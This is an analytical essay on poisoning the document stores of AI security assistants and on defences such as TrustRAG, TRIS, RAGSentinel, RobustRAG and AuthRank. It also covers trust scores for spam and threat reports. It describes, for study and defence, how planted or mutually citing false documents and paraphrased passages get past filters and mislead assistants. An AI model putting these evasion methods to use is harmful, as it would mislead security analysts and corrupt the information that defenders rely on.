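A data void is a subject on which few genuine documents exist, so a false document has few relevant ones to outrank. Every new threat starts as a data void. Suppose a system retrieves the five highest-scoring documents. If its corpus holds 50 good reports on an old piece of malware, a false report must outscore at least 46 of them to be retrieved. But if the malware appeared yesterday and the corpus holds two reports on it, the false report only has to outscore documents on other subjects.

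An attacker who is behind the new malware knows its name and behaviour before any defender does, so he can publish a false account before the first true one. He might blame another group, recommend a fix that doesn't work or name an innocent company's domain as the malware's control server.

The model cannot fall back on its training either, because its training data may predate the threat. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested general models and specialised security agents on tasks such as naming the group behind an attack. They linked 22 per cent of cases with general models, and 28 per cent with security agents, to patterns from emerging threats that the model had not seen before. In one case, an agent named a tool that the attackers had since replaced with a newer one. Conflicting reports were another frequent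 cause of failure, at 25 and 19 per cent respectively. These difficulties arose without an attacker's involvement, and a false report would add to them.

On settled subjects, a filter could treat a document's contradiction of the existing corpus as a warning sign. Suppose that 5 per cent of incoming documents are false, and that 90 per cent of false documents but only 1 per cent of true ones contradict the corpus. A contradiction then multiplies the odds that a document is false by 90, which raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 83 per cent.

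In the first days of a new threat, researchers keep revising one another's findings, so perhaps 60 per cent of true documents contradict an earlier one. A contradiction then multiplies the odds that a document is false by only 1.5, which brings the probability to about 7 per cent. A filter that rejected documents for contradicting earlier ones would discard about 13 true reports for every false one. The discarded reports would include the corrections that defenders most need.

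CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG are a particular problem for security work because both present a false answer as an update, and genuine security news consists largely of updates. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that poisoned text written this way has the same form as a legitimate restatement, so it can't be identified by how it is written.

Accepting only official sources would avoid some of this, but it would also delay information. *False Alarms, Real Damage* cites earlier work in which a system picked up relevant Twitter posts up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed the flaw they described. An assistant restricted to the database would have had no information about that flaw in the meantime.

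### How realistic the laboratory tests are

PoisonedRAG's success rates came from a simple system that searched whole passages and gave the ones closest to the question directly to the model. Many commercial systems also cut documents into smaller pieces and use a second model, called a reranker, to read the question together with each piece and keep only the pieces that seem to answer it.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) added two steps to a simple retrieval system, cutting documents into pieces and reranking the pieces. In the simple system, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 84 to 93 per cent of the time across six language models and three sets of questions. With the added steps, it succeeded 12 to 17 per cent of the time. Cutting up a document can separate the part that matches the search from the part that changes the answer, and a reranker ranks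 pieces higher when they make sense by themselves.

An attacker who allows for that protection can overcome it. Nie and colleagues wrote a new attack whose pieces each worked on their own, and it succeeded 89 to 96 per cent of the time in the fuller system. With very short pieces of 128 characters, the rate fell to between 70 and 86 per cent. The new attack takes more work than PoisonedRAG because the attacker needs a public reranker similar to the real one to practise on, but he doesn't need to know how the system will split its documents. The researchers did not test CorruptRAG, which might have succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG in the fuller system because its passages are short and answer the question directly.

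An attack's success also depends on the model and the corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios against each of five models. Seven succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.3, nine against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Meta's Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the difference between seven and nine means little, but Llama 4 did much worse than the other two. In a separate test on a collection of security questions and answers, only 11 per cent of attacks succeeded overall, because the search returned the planted documents together less than half the time. The 90 per cent figures may therefore not apply to a security team's own corpus.

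Most of these experiments also begin with the false document already in the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 64 attack studies placed false material there before the search. About half of the 64 also assumed that the attacker knew the target, usually a particular question, in advance.

The second assumption, that an attacker can predict the questions, is fairly safe for a security assistant. Analysts ask predictable things about a new threat, such as who is behind it, which products it affects and how to stop it. Whether the first assumption holds, that the attacker can add documents, depends on where the documents come from. Adding one to a company's private incident records would take an insider's help or a break-in. If the corpus takes in open feeds, blogs or copies of Wikipedia, the attacker could add a document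 by publishing it in one of those sources. If the assistant searches the live web, anyone who can publish a web page could do the same.

### Planted articles on the open web

Advertisers already exploit this. Some companies sell "generative engine optimisation", which means getting a client mentioned in AI answers, for example by publishing articles for the assistants to find. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed such a service making major assistants recommend a product as the best of its kind within days. The product did not exist, so the planted articles must have caused the recommendation.

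In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one of these operations. They invented a company, paid a vendor for two articles promoting it, and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three Chinese publishing platforms for the other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting those brands, and repeated the process. This led them to 1,985 accounts with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Many accounts had names suggesting news outlets or experts, but the typical one on Bilibili, a large video and article site, had nine followers, so the articles were evidently meant for search programs.

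In October 2026 the researchers put ten buyers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants, up to three times each. For the nine questions about products and services, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 per cent of these pages. Including copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2 per cent. Counting every page that named the client raised it to 20 per cent, but that figure includes honest coverage. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited the network most, at 18 per cent by the strictest count. ChatGPT cited no page that the researchers could trace to the network's accounts or copies of their articles.

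In a larger set of questions put to eight of the assistants, answers named the network's clients 52 per cent of the time and the leading brand in each category 68 per cent of the time. The clients' rate is high for little-known brands, but the articles may not be the reason, because some clients also had genuine coverage. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59 per cent of the time when a cited page also named it, and 15 per cent of the time otherwise. This is consistent with planted pages changing answers, but a brand's popularity would produce the same pattern. Clients that published more articles were not named more often.

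The phrase "one king and four queens" is the clearest trace of the network's articles in Wenxin's answers. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers used the phrase, with one of the network's clients as king. The network had published 1,185 articles naming that client since June 2024, many of them with this ranking. Of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the ranking in their titles.

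These articles were advertisements, and many may have been accurate. They are indirect evidence about attacks on security assistants, but they fill a gap in the laboratory work. The network had no special access to any assistant's corpus. It published on ordinary platforms and guessed what buyers would ask, and its articles reached real products that companies maintain and update.

How often assistants cited an account depended heavily on the platform. At least one assistant cited 13 of the 62 accounts that promoted the clients on Baidu's own publishing site, compared with four of 391 on Bilibili. Whether an assistant cites a false threat report probably also depends on where it is posted. Assistants may also be more likely than older search engines to use obscure pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared results for 11,500 queries and found that ordinary Google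 search was more likely than Google's AI Overviews or Gemini to draw on popular websites and those of governments and universities.

Public exposure did not stop the network. The number of its Bilibili accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall after the March broadcast. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its example, however, and the share of articles with rankings in their titles dropped from 50 per cent in December 2025 to 18 per cent in September 2026. The bicycle campaign changed within days, and in early September 71 of its 80 new articles were no longer rankings. These were mainly buying guides, articles tied to the news, and supposed corrections that described rankings or AI answers as misleading and then gave the client's "real" standing. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding detection or its client had asked for something new. The supposed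 corrections had much the same form as CorruptRAG's passages.

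## How retrieval systems limit the effect of false documents

Few researchers have tried to keep false documents out of the corpus. Among 56 studies of defences, Xu and colleagues found only four that were mainly about protecting it, although most attackers in the research plant their documents there. The methods below apply after the search has returned a false document.

Each defence against false documents depends on something the attacker can't do. Filters that discard suspicious text work only if the attacker leaves a recognisable trace. Systems that combine separate answers work only if he controls no more than a minority of the useful passages, and systems that rank documents by source work only if he can't fake a good source.

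### Filtering suspicious text

An attacker who wants five false passages for one question will often have a language model write five versions of the same story, so the passages' vectors are close together. *GuardRAG* (2026) checked 900 cases and found that in 896 of them, the false passages were closer to one another than to the genuine ones.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to filter retrieved passages. It sorts them into two groups by their vectors and discards a group whose members are unusually alike. It also compares the passages' wording, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single false one. The language model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever it rates as more reliable.

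With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time with one false passage per question and 98 per cent at the highest level of poisoning. TrustRAG reduced these rates to 9 and 2 per cent, but took about twice as long as a system without it. Against a single false passage, the grouping step alone reduced the success rate only from 73 to 50 per cent. At the highest level of poisoning, TrustRAG still answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly. Few genuine passages can have remained at that level, so most of those answers presumably came from the model's training.

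A model's training data contains nothing about malware that appeared yesterday. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about invented events, which the model could answer only from the retrieved documents. With no attack, TrustRAG discarded 91 per cent of those documents, and accuracy fell from 29 to 6 per cent.

Some filters also do well in tests because the test attacks are carelessly written. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every false passage so that the search will find it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* removed only this copied question from the original passages. The search still returned 93 per cent of them, but RAGuard, a filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), missed 76 per cent of the false passages, up from 19 per cent. The RAGuard paper had tested the filter on passages that GPT-4 or people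 had rewritten, but apparently not on this simpler change.

Filters can also discard genuine documents by mistake, but 12 of the 21 evaluations that *Ranking Is Not Deciding* surveyed did not report how often this happened at the setting the filter would actually use. The paper also measured TrustRAG's grouping step, which discarded 24 per cent of genuine documents. A defence can even introduce the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before, a harm that success rates can hide. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found this in *Prevented is Not Protected* by comparing answers to the same questions with and without each defence.

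### Two recent filters

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks on the 50 documents that a search returns. The system first computes new vectors with a second encoder, sorts the documents into three groups and keeps the largest. It then drops any document whose opening words nearly repeat the question. In an optional third check, a language model answers the question without using the retrieved documents, and the system drops documents that clearly contradict this answer. If the model is unsure, the document stays.

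| Questions | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers under attack with TRIS | Correct answers with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 58% | 74% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 76% | 82% |

These results use only the first two checks, which keep the total time to about 0.35 seconds per question. The check for repeated questions accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the attack's success, and by itself lowered the success rate on Natural Questions to 4 per cent. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the search found the false documents almost as easily, and the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time on Natural Questions and 44 per cent on HotpotQA. The third check lowered the Natural Questions rate from 32 to 15 per cent, but added 16 to 19 seconds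 per question.

The third check also requires a model trained on the subject. Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, and the model was uncertain every time, so the check removed nothing. The other two checks still caught all 30 false documents. For a new threat, however, the grouping step would be almost the only obstacle to an attacker who paraphrases, and it could keep his documents if they were in the largest group. TRIS has no formal guarantee, and its designers have not yet tested it against an attacker who knows which second encoder it uses.

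In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for their filter. The filter runs the question through a separate encoder, first alone and then with each document, and records how each document changes the encoder's internal numbers. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains, a central point that a few extreme documents can't move far. It treats documents far from both this point and their nearest neighbours as suspect, and passes at most half of the retrieved documents (rounded up) to the language model.

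According to the theorem, RAGSentinel removes every false document if fewer than half are false and the false ones lie far enough from the genuine ones. Nobody can check the second condition while the system is in use, because that would require knowing which documents are false. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not meet it.

The condition also gets harder to meet as false documents accumulate. If *f* of *k* documents are false, they can move the central point away from the centre of the genuine documents by at most

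*k*/(*k* − 2*f*)

times the largest distance between two genuine documents. With ten documents, this is 1.25 times for one false document and 5 times for four. In the experiments, once four of ten documents were false, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Four is still a minority, so the theorem's other conditions must often have failed.

With one false document in ten, RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32–61 per cent to 3–11 per cent across three models and three sets of questions. Each question took 0.85 to 1.16 seconds, about twice as long as without the filter. With no attack, accuracy stayed at 82 per cent in the best case but fell from 76 to 61 per cent in the worst.

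Quan and colleagues also tried three attacks targeting particular steps of the filter. These raised the success rate slightly, for example from 8 to 11 per cent on HotpotQA. The simulated attacker knew the method but had no access to the encoder. A real attacker might be able to guess that the system uses the default encoder, BGE-M3, which is public, and practise on a copy.

Evading a filter can also make an attack weaker. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested a grouping filter against attackers who knew about it. Their attacks succeeded only 12 per cent of the time with synonyms and 8 per cent with paraphrases. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tried three attacks meant to evade its defences, using 72 false claims about building rules. None did better than the ordinary attack, even with the defences off.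 One version put the false claim beside a genuine supporting sentence, which apparently made the model less likely to change its answer from the true value. But the defences' own designers ran these attacks, and a more determined attacker might get further. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, an attacker who knew the paper's experimental filter got 98 per cent of his false documents past it.

### Answering from each passage separately

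*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits the effect of false passages without trying to recognise them. It normally gives the language model one passage at a time and combines the separate answers. A false passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't change how the model reads the others. This should weaken attacks like CorruptRAG, whose passages describe the true answer as outdated, because the model never receives such a passage together with the evidence it is meant to discredit.

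For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG takes a vote. Suppose seven passages lead to answer A and three to answer B, a margin of four. If an attacker replaces one of A's passages with a false one for B, then A loses a vote and B gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. After *c* replacements, A is certain to win only if

4 > 2*c*.

One replacement leaves A ahead by 6 to 4. Two produce a 5–5 tie, so there is no guarantee.

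This is an example of certified robustness, a proof that an output cannot change if at most a stated number of inputs are false. The proof holds no matter what the attacker writes, even if they know exactly how the system works.

An attacker who can only add passages may have less power. His additions push the lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten, so the guarantee depends on which answer those passages supported. If the two lowest both supported B, two false passages for B replace them and A still wins by 7 to 3. If both supported A, the result is again a tie.

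The same calculation can show whether an attack could have changed the result of an observed vote. If answer A wins 7–3 and at most one passage is false, A would have won without the attack. If two could be false, A might not have won, and a cautious system would decline to answer. Even a certified answer can be wrong if most of the genuine passages are wrong.

Open questions are harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It discards the rare ones, and the model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing any passages. (Another version adds up the model's predictions for the next word, so that each passage has only a limited influence on every word.)

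In the tests with short answers, RobustRAG ignored passages for which the model answered "I don't know". It kept a keyword if it appeared in at least a fifth of the remaining answers, or in three of them, whichever was fewer. With ten informative answers, a keyword had to appear twice, so one false passage could not introduce a new word. With five or fewer, one appearance was enough. A new threat may well have fewer than five informative reports, so one false passage about it could get its keywords through.

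Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on ten web passages per question. They could prove that it would answer correctly even if any one passage were false for 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but for only 26 to 38 per cent of short-answer questions. RobustRAG answered 53 to 71 per cent of the short-answer questions correctly when there was no attack, so many of its correct answers had no such guarantee. The attacks they tried succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system.

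The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are false. In practice it can fail with far fewer, because irrelevant passages contribute no votes. If only two of the ten passages answer the question correctly, two false ones are enough for a tie. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone if the false ones outnumbered the useful ones.

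Reading passages separately also makes it hard to combine facts. One report may link a piece of malware to a server and another may link the server to a group, but neither report alone shows who is behind the malware. Bin Munir and colleagues tested their own simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions often need two passages. It answered between 5 and 67 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the settings and the run, and they could not explain the lowest result.

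*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) compares the documents with one another and looks for a large set that contains no contradictions, giving more weight to documents that rank higher in the search results. It includes a proof of robustness. An attacker who knew about the contradiction check could get past it more often, but the documents he had to write did less harm. The check may work poorly for new threats, because genuine early reports often contradict each other. A version rebuilt for *Ranking Is Not Deciding* discarded 42 per cent of genuine documents.

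### Ranking documents by source

AuthRank, the system by Jia and colleagues, scores each document by how much the rest of the corpus supports it. Similarly, a person who reads two conflicting reports about a hacking group would probably check who wrote them.

Threat reports rarely cite one another formally, so AuthRank infers the citations. A language model, Gemma 2 27B, compares two documents' claims and keywords and rates from 0 to 1 how far one continues the other. If the documents are related, AuthRank links the newer one to the older one and uses the rating as the link's strength. To save time, it skips pairs whose vectors are not similar enough. Building the links initially can take a few hours.

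AuthRank then applies PageRank, the formula that Google used to rank web pages. The authority of document *i* is

*a*(*i*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β × Σ *a*(*j*) × *w*(*j*,*i*)/*W*(*j*).

Here *n* is the number of documents, and the sum covers every document *j* that links to *i*. The strength of that link is *w*(*j*,*i*), and *W*(*j*) is the total strength of all *j*'s links. Jia and colleagues set β to 0.85. A document therefore starts with an authority of 0.15/*n* and receives a share of the authority of each document that cites it. If nothing cites it, it keeps only the starting amount. If three uncited documents each link only to it, its authority is 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55 times the starting amount.

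Older documents have had more time to collect citations, so AuthRank reduces their authority after a set period. In the researchers' settings, a document then loses one percentage point each month, so after another 30 months it keeps 70 per cent of its authority.

AuthRank also adds an author score, the average authority of the author's earlier documents. If a document has several authors, AuthRank averages their scores. This gives a new report by an established author some authority before anyone has cited it. AuthRank then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the corpus is 0 and the highest is 1.

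For each question, the search first finds the 2*k* most similar passages, twice as many as the model will receive. AuthRank then picks the *k* with the highest authority scores. The similarity search prevents a famous but irrelevant document from being selected on authority alone. The model also receives the scores, with instructions to prefer high-scoring documents.

Jia and colleagues tested this on MS MARCO with one to five false documents per question. Accuracy rose by "about 10–15%" in most cases, which probably means percentage points. The data had no authors or dates, so the test could not measure the effects of time decay or author scores.

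They also ran five questions about well-known hacking groups against a collection of about 300 excerpts from threat reports and public sources, planting ten false passages for each question.

| Question | True answer | Planted answer | Best genuine source and score | Highest false score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Cozy Bear affiliated with? | Russia | China | Wikipedia, 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
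| What kind of organisation is Fancy Bear? | State-sponsored | Independent firm | CrowdStrike blog, 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Financial and cryptocurrency targets | Education and open-source software | Wikipedia, 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Crime | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A criminal group | A desert spider | Cyware blog, 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

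Source ranking can help when false passages outnumber genuine ones. For the Cozy Bear question, the search returned only one genuine article, so a majority vote would have favored the false passages, but the article's high score let the model use it instead.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that five questions are too few to estimate a success rate. They also don't report what the model would have answered without AuthRank. These groups are famous, so some of the answers may already have been in the model's training data.

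### When every retrieved document is false

For the question about Scattered Spider's purpose, the first search returned only false passages. AuthRank could only select and reorder them, so neither it nor any other re-ranking method could have helped. A vote would have confirmed the planted answer, and a perfect filter would have left nothing to answer from.

The model declined to answer because none of the passages had much authority. This was the right output, because an analyst who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be correct, and a few poorly supported passages can't justify that much confidence.

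A wider search might have done even better, because the collection contained a genuine article describing Scattered Spider as a criminal group, which the search found for the next question. A system could try a larger *k* or different wording before it gives up. This won't help if the threat is new and no genuine report exists.

Jia and colleagues also tested a case with no genuine reports. They imagined an attacker who plans to use a new domain for malware and first publishes a blog post saying that the domain is harmless and that analysts should suppress alerts about it. Without AuthRank, the model relied on the post and wrongly labeled the domain benign. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, a different document ranked first, and the model gave a "don't know" answer.

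Some of the other defences would handle these cases badly because they are designed to always give the model at least one document. When filtering would discard every document, RAGSentinel keeps the least suspicious one, and TRIS goes back to the full unfiltered set and logs a warning. This may be reasonable for trivia questions, but a security assistant could then pass on documents that the filter had just rejected.

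Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. The attacker failed to plant his answer about Scattered Spider, but he kept the system from giving the correct one. AuthRank would give a low score to a genuine first report from an unknown author, and Jia and colleagues did not measure how often it suppresses such reports. The refusals depended on the model following instructions about the scores. A fixed rule, such as refusing when no document scores above a certain level, would be more predictable, but five questions give little basis for choosing that level.

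### False documents that cite each other

Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about AuthRank. One who does could plant documents that support each other. Suppose he publishes a false report, followed by nine more documents that each link only to it. By the PageRank formula, the first report's authority is

1 + 9 × 0.85 = 8.65

times the starting amount, more than twice that of a genuine report with three such citations. He doesn't even need to write citations, because AuthRank infers them from similar content. Nine documents that build on the same false story might be enough.

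False documents would not necessarily outweigh a Wikipedia article that much of the corpus supports. They would be most effective when a threat is new and genuine reports have had little time to gather support.

The attacker could also get honest authors to support him. If he is behind the malware, he can publish the first report on it, with accurate technical details and one false claim about who made it. Later honest reports will describe the same details, and AuthRank may treat them as continuations of his report. Jia and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their language model sometimes linked genuine and false documents because the false ones also contained true facts. The attacker could also publish under a respected author's name and inherit that author's score, unless somebody checks who wrote the document.

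One suggested defense is to give starting authority only to a small set of verified authors. In the example above, the nine planted documents would then have no authority to pass on to the false report. The accurate-looking first report would still be a problem, because verified authors might later appear to cite it. The other suggestion is to require agreement from several authors, which helps only if the authors really are different people.

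## Weighting reports by the reporter's record

AuthRank gives a new document some authority if its author's earlier documents have gathered support. Threat feeds and spam filters can similarly give each reporter a trust score, count reports from reliable reporters more heavily, and adjust the scores as reports prove right or wrong.

Suppose trust scores run from 0 to 1, and a filter blocks a message once the scores of the people who reported it as spam add up to more than 5. Six reporters with scores of 0.9 can block a message, but it takes 51 with scores of 0.1. The filter then moves the score of anyone who agreed with its decision 30 per cent of the way towards 1, and halves the score of anyone who disagreed.

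But the reporters themselves produced the decision. Suppose an attacker reports a harmless newsletter from ten accounts, each with a score of 0.6. The total is 6, so the filter blocks the newsletter. His accounts' scores rise to 0.72, while the score of a subscriber who marks the newsletter as legitimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Next time the attacker needs only seven accounts, and reports from the people most likely to contradict him count for half as much.

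Evidence from outside the crowd can break this circle. If an employee read the newsletter and found it harmless, the ten accounts' scores would fall to 0.3 each, and their total of 3 would no longer be enough to block anything. But employees can check only a small share of the reports, which is why databases rely on a crowd.

### Two systems for spam reports

Cloudmark's trust system came from Vipul's Razor, a free program for sharing fingerprints of spam messages. Vipul Ved Prakash, who wrote Razor and co-founded Cloudmark, described the system in Haskins's *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (2005). Each fingerprint has a confidence value between −100 (legitimate) and 100 (spam), which depends on how many trusted people reported the message and how much trust each has. Users can also report that a message is not spam, which lowers the value. When trusted reporters largely agree, the system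 gives a trust point to a few of them and takes one or more points from some who disagreed.

At first, the only trusted reporters were Prakash, some early users and people at Cloudmark. New users who tended to agree with them gained trust, then helped select the next trusted users. Prakash argued that this made the system harder to cheat over time, because a spammer would have to win over more and more trusted users. The spammer would also have to earn trust first, by reporting spam correctly.

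This is a reasonable defence against a few impatient spammers. But Prakash did not describe any later check of the consensus against outside evidence, so a large enough group of dishonest users could help decide which users are trusted next. Cloudmark kept many details secret, which makes it hard to judge how large such a group would have to be.

Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, published a complete algorithm of this kind. It groups nearly identical messages and adds up the trust scores of the trusted users who reported each group as spam. If the total passes a threshold, the system treats the whole group as spam. A reward changes a user's trust to

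old trust + α × (1 − old trust),

and a penalty changes it to

old trust − β × old trust.

The filter in the first example uses these formulas with α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the values the researchers chose for their tests on real data. Their system rewards a user at most once a day but penalises every wrong report, so users lose trust more easily than they gain it.

The researchers tested it on 30 days of reports to a large email provider, whose users sent about 1.5 million reports a day about messages that the existing spam filter had let through. An expert at the provider had labelled some of these messages as definite spam. Small groups of trusted users, mostly with a few thousand members each, reported an average of about 13 per cent of this spam. Twenty such groups, with 34,803 users in total, together reported 43.8 per cent. The same groups had covered 40.8 per cent before the system added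 anyone, so most of the coverage came from choosing good users at the start.

Trusted users were also quicker, sending 92 per cent of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5 per cent for other users. However, the 43.8 per cent figure applies to a system that acts on a single trusted report. Coverage dropped considerably when more than one was required.

These results show that a reporter's record can help a filter catch spam early. It is still unknown how often the system would block legitimate mail, because nobody had labelled the legitimate messages. The results also reveal little about attacks. The researchers ran the system on old reports, so nobody was trying to cheat it, and it penalised few users.

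The algorithm lowers a user's trust only for calling a message legitimate when the community has called it spam, so somebody who reports harmless messages as spam loses nothing. This gap matters more for threat feeds than for spam. It would be very useful to somebody who wants a competitor's mail or website blocked. Zheleva and colleagues noticed the gap but thought it would not help spammers, who want their own mail delivered. The researchers suggest that operators could also lower the trust of people who report messages the operators consider legitimate, which again requires a judgement from outside the crowd.

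The researchers set the spam threshold at 0.2 per cent of the number of trusted users, which is about 70 for 34,803 users. An attacker would still need about 70 accounts with nearly full trust, or about 230 with the minimum trust of 0.3.

### A patient attacker

One simple trust score is

(right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2),

where "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and incorrect reports. A new reporter starts at 1/2, and the score approaches the share of correct reports as the record grows. If a reporter's accuracy never changes, and every level of accuracy was equally likely to begin with, the score is the probability that the next report will be correct.

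After 98 correct reports and no wrong ones, an attacker has a score of 99/100, or 0.99. One false report lowers it only to 99/101, or 0.98. After nine more, it is 99/110, or 0.90, the same score as an honest newcomer with eight correct reports and no wrong ones.

The formula fails here because the attacker's accuracy isn't constant. He can report 98 machines that are openly scanning the whole internet, then falsely report the one address he cares about.

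A repository could penalise wrong reports more heavily. If each wrong report counts as 20, the attacker's first lie lowers his score to 99/120, or about 0.83. But an honest reporter with 98 correct reports and two mistakes would then score 99/140, or about 0.71, so their reports would carry less weight than the attacker's.

Zheleva and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated 1,000 users, 15 per cent of them malicious. The malicious users sent some correct reports to gain trust, the honest users made some mistakes, and the system trusted anyone with a score of at least 0.9.

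| Reward (α) | Penalty (β) | Malicious users' share of the trusted group | Share of honest users in the trusted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |

Small rewards did more to keep malicious users out than large penalties. With small rewards, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the last malicious users but also excluded about one honest user in six. Raising it to 0.9 excluded more honest users with no further benefit.

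The formulas show why harsh penalties hurt honest users. Suppose a user with a trust of 0.99 makes one mistake, and rewards are small (α = 0.1). The user needs one rewarded day to get back above 0.9 if the penalty is 0.1, 16 days if it is 0.5, and 21 if it is 0.9. Under the harshest penalty, a user who randomly made a mistake in one report out of 50 would be outside the trusted group about a third of the time.

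Malicious users who always reported correctly got into the trusted group whatever the penalty. They made up less than 20 per cent of the group as long as they held only 15 per cent of all accounts. In the researchers' system, such users can do little harm until they start lying, but the system can penalize them only after somebody discovers the lie. An attacker who wants to keep a shop offline for one important day may be willing to lose the accounts afterwards.

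*IPEK* (2026), a design for networks in which vehicles warn one another about events on the road, addresses a related attack, in which a vehicle earns high trust through accurate warnings and then uses it to give honest vehicles bad ratings. Once a vehicle has rated at least three others, the system compares its ratings with the median rating. An honest witness should differ from the median only for the few vehicles it has caught lying, while a dishonest one differs for many. In a threat feed, this test might expose somebody who accuses many harmless websites, but it would probably miss an attacker with a single target, who would look like an honest witness reporting something the others had missed.

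### CrowdSec's scores

CrowdSec uses outside evidence as well as agreement. Its free software, the Security Engine, searches a server's logs for signs of attack, such as repeated failed logins, and can report the responsible address. According to CrowdSec, more than 300,000 engines send over 60 million reports a day.

CrowdSec first judges the detection rule that produced a report. Each rule has a confidence level from 0 to 3, which reflects how certain it is that the behaviour was hostile and not, for example, the result of a badly configured server. The company keeps all reports from level 3 rules, 50 per cent from level 2, 25 per cent from level 1 and none from level 0.

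It also scores how easily an attacker could have forged the address the rule recorded, as one did in the attack on Tor that gus described.

CrowdSec then scores the engine that sent the report. An engine gains trust by reporting regularly over a long period. It also gains trust when it reports an address that one of the company's honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to be attacked, later reports for the same kind of attack. CrowdSec treats the honeypots' reports as true, using only rules for which forged addresses are not a problem. An engine loses trust if other users have reported its own address, since a criminal may be running it on a rented or hijacked machine.

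CrowdSec adds an address to its list only if at least 50 engines report it, and some kinds of attack require many more. These engines must be spread across many networks, and each must have at least six months of accurate reports. CrowdSec also excludes addresses it knows are safe, such as those of content delivery networks. Employees regularly examine decisions that look doubtful and can replay old reports under different rules if they suspect poisoning.

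The honeypots make the system less circular than Cloudmark's early design. But CrowdSec says that honeypots detect only blind, internet-wide scanning, and that its own advantage is detecting targeted attacks on real servers. Honeypots can seldom confirm reports of targeted attacks, so the decision depends mostly on whether enough engines agree. An attacker can also earn a good record by reporting scans, because any server on the public internet will receive some.

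CrowdSec excludes reports from modified or home-made rules by comparing the fingerprint that the user's engine sends with that of the published rule. This keeps out reports from well-meaning users whose changes have made a rule unreliable. It probably does less to stop attackers, because the engine is open-source software running on their own machines, and an unmodified rule will report whatever they put in the logs.

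What would it cost to get one harmless address listed? Suppose a small rented server costs $5 a month. Fifty servers for six months would cost

50 × 6 × $5 = $1,500.

If the rule required 500 engines, the cost would be $15,000. The attacker would also have to rent from many hosting companies and keep every engine running without long interruptions. After that, he could use the same engines against other targets until CrowdSec noticed.

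These are rough lower limits, because CrowdSec doesn't publish its exact thresholds or how many networks it requires. Fifty engines reporting an address that nobody else has reported might also attract attention. The wait would deter most vandals, but a criminal group or a determined competitor could probably afford the attack.

### The claim of zero false positives

CrowdSec says its curated blocklists have "zero false positives", meaning they never list a harmless address. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of this. CrowdSec quotes a customer, the French telecommunications company Trinaps, which reports 66.6 million blocked attempts without a false positive. But a customer can count only the mistakes somebody notices, and a visitor who can't reach a website may go elsewhere without complaining.

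CrowdSec was more cautious in its *FAQ*, an older page, which acknowledges that its system could classify a safe address as dangerous.

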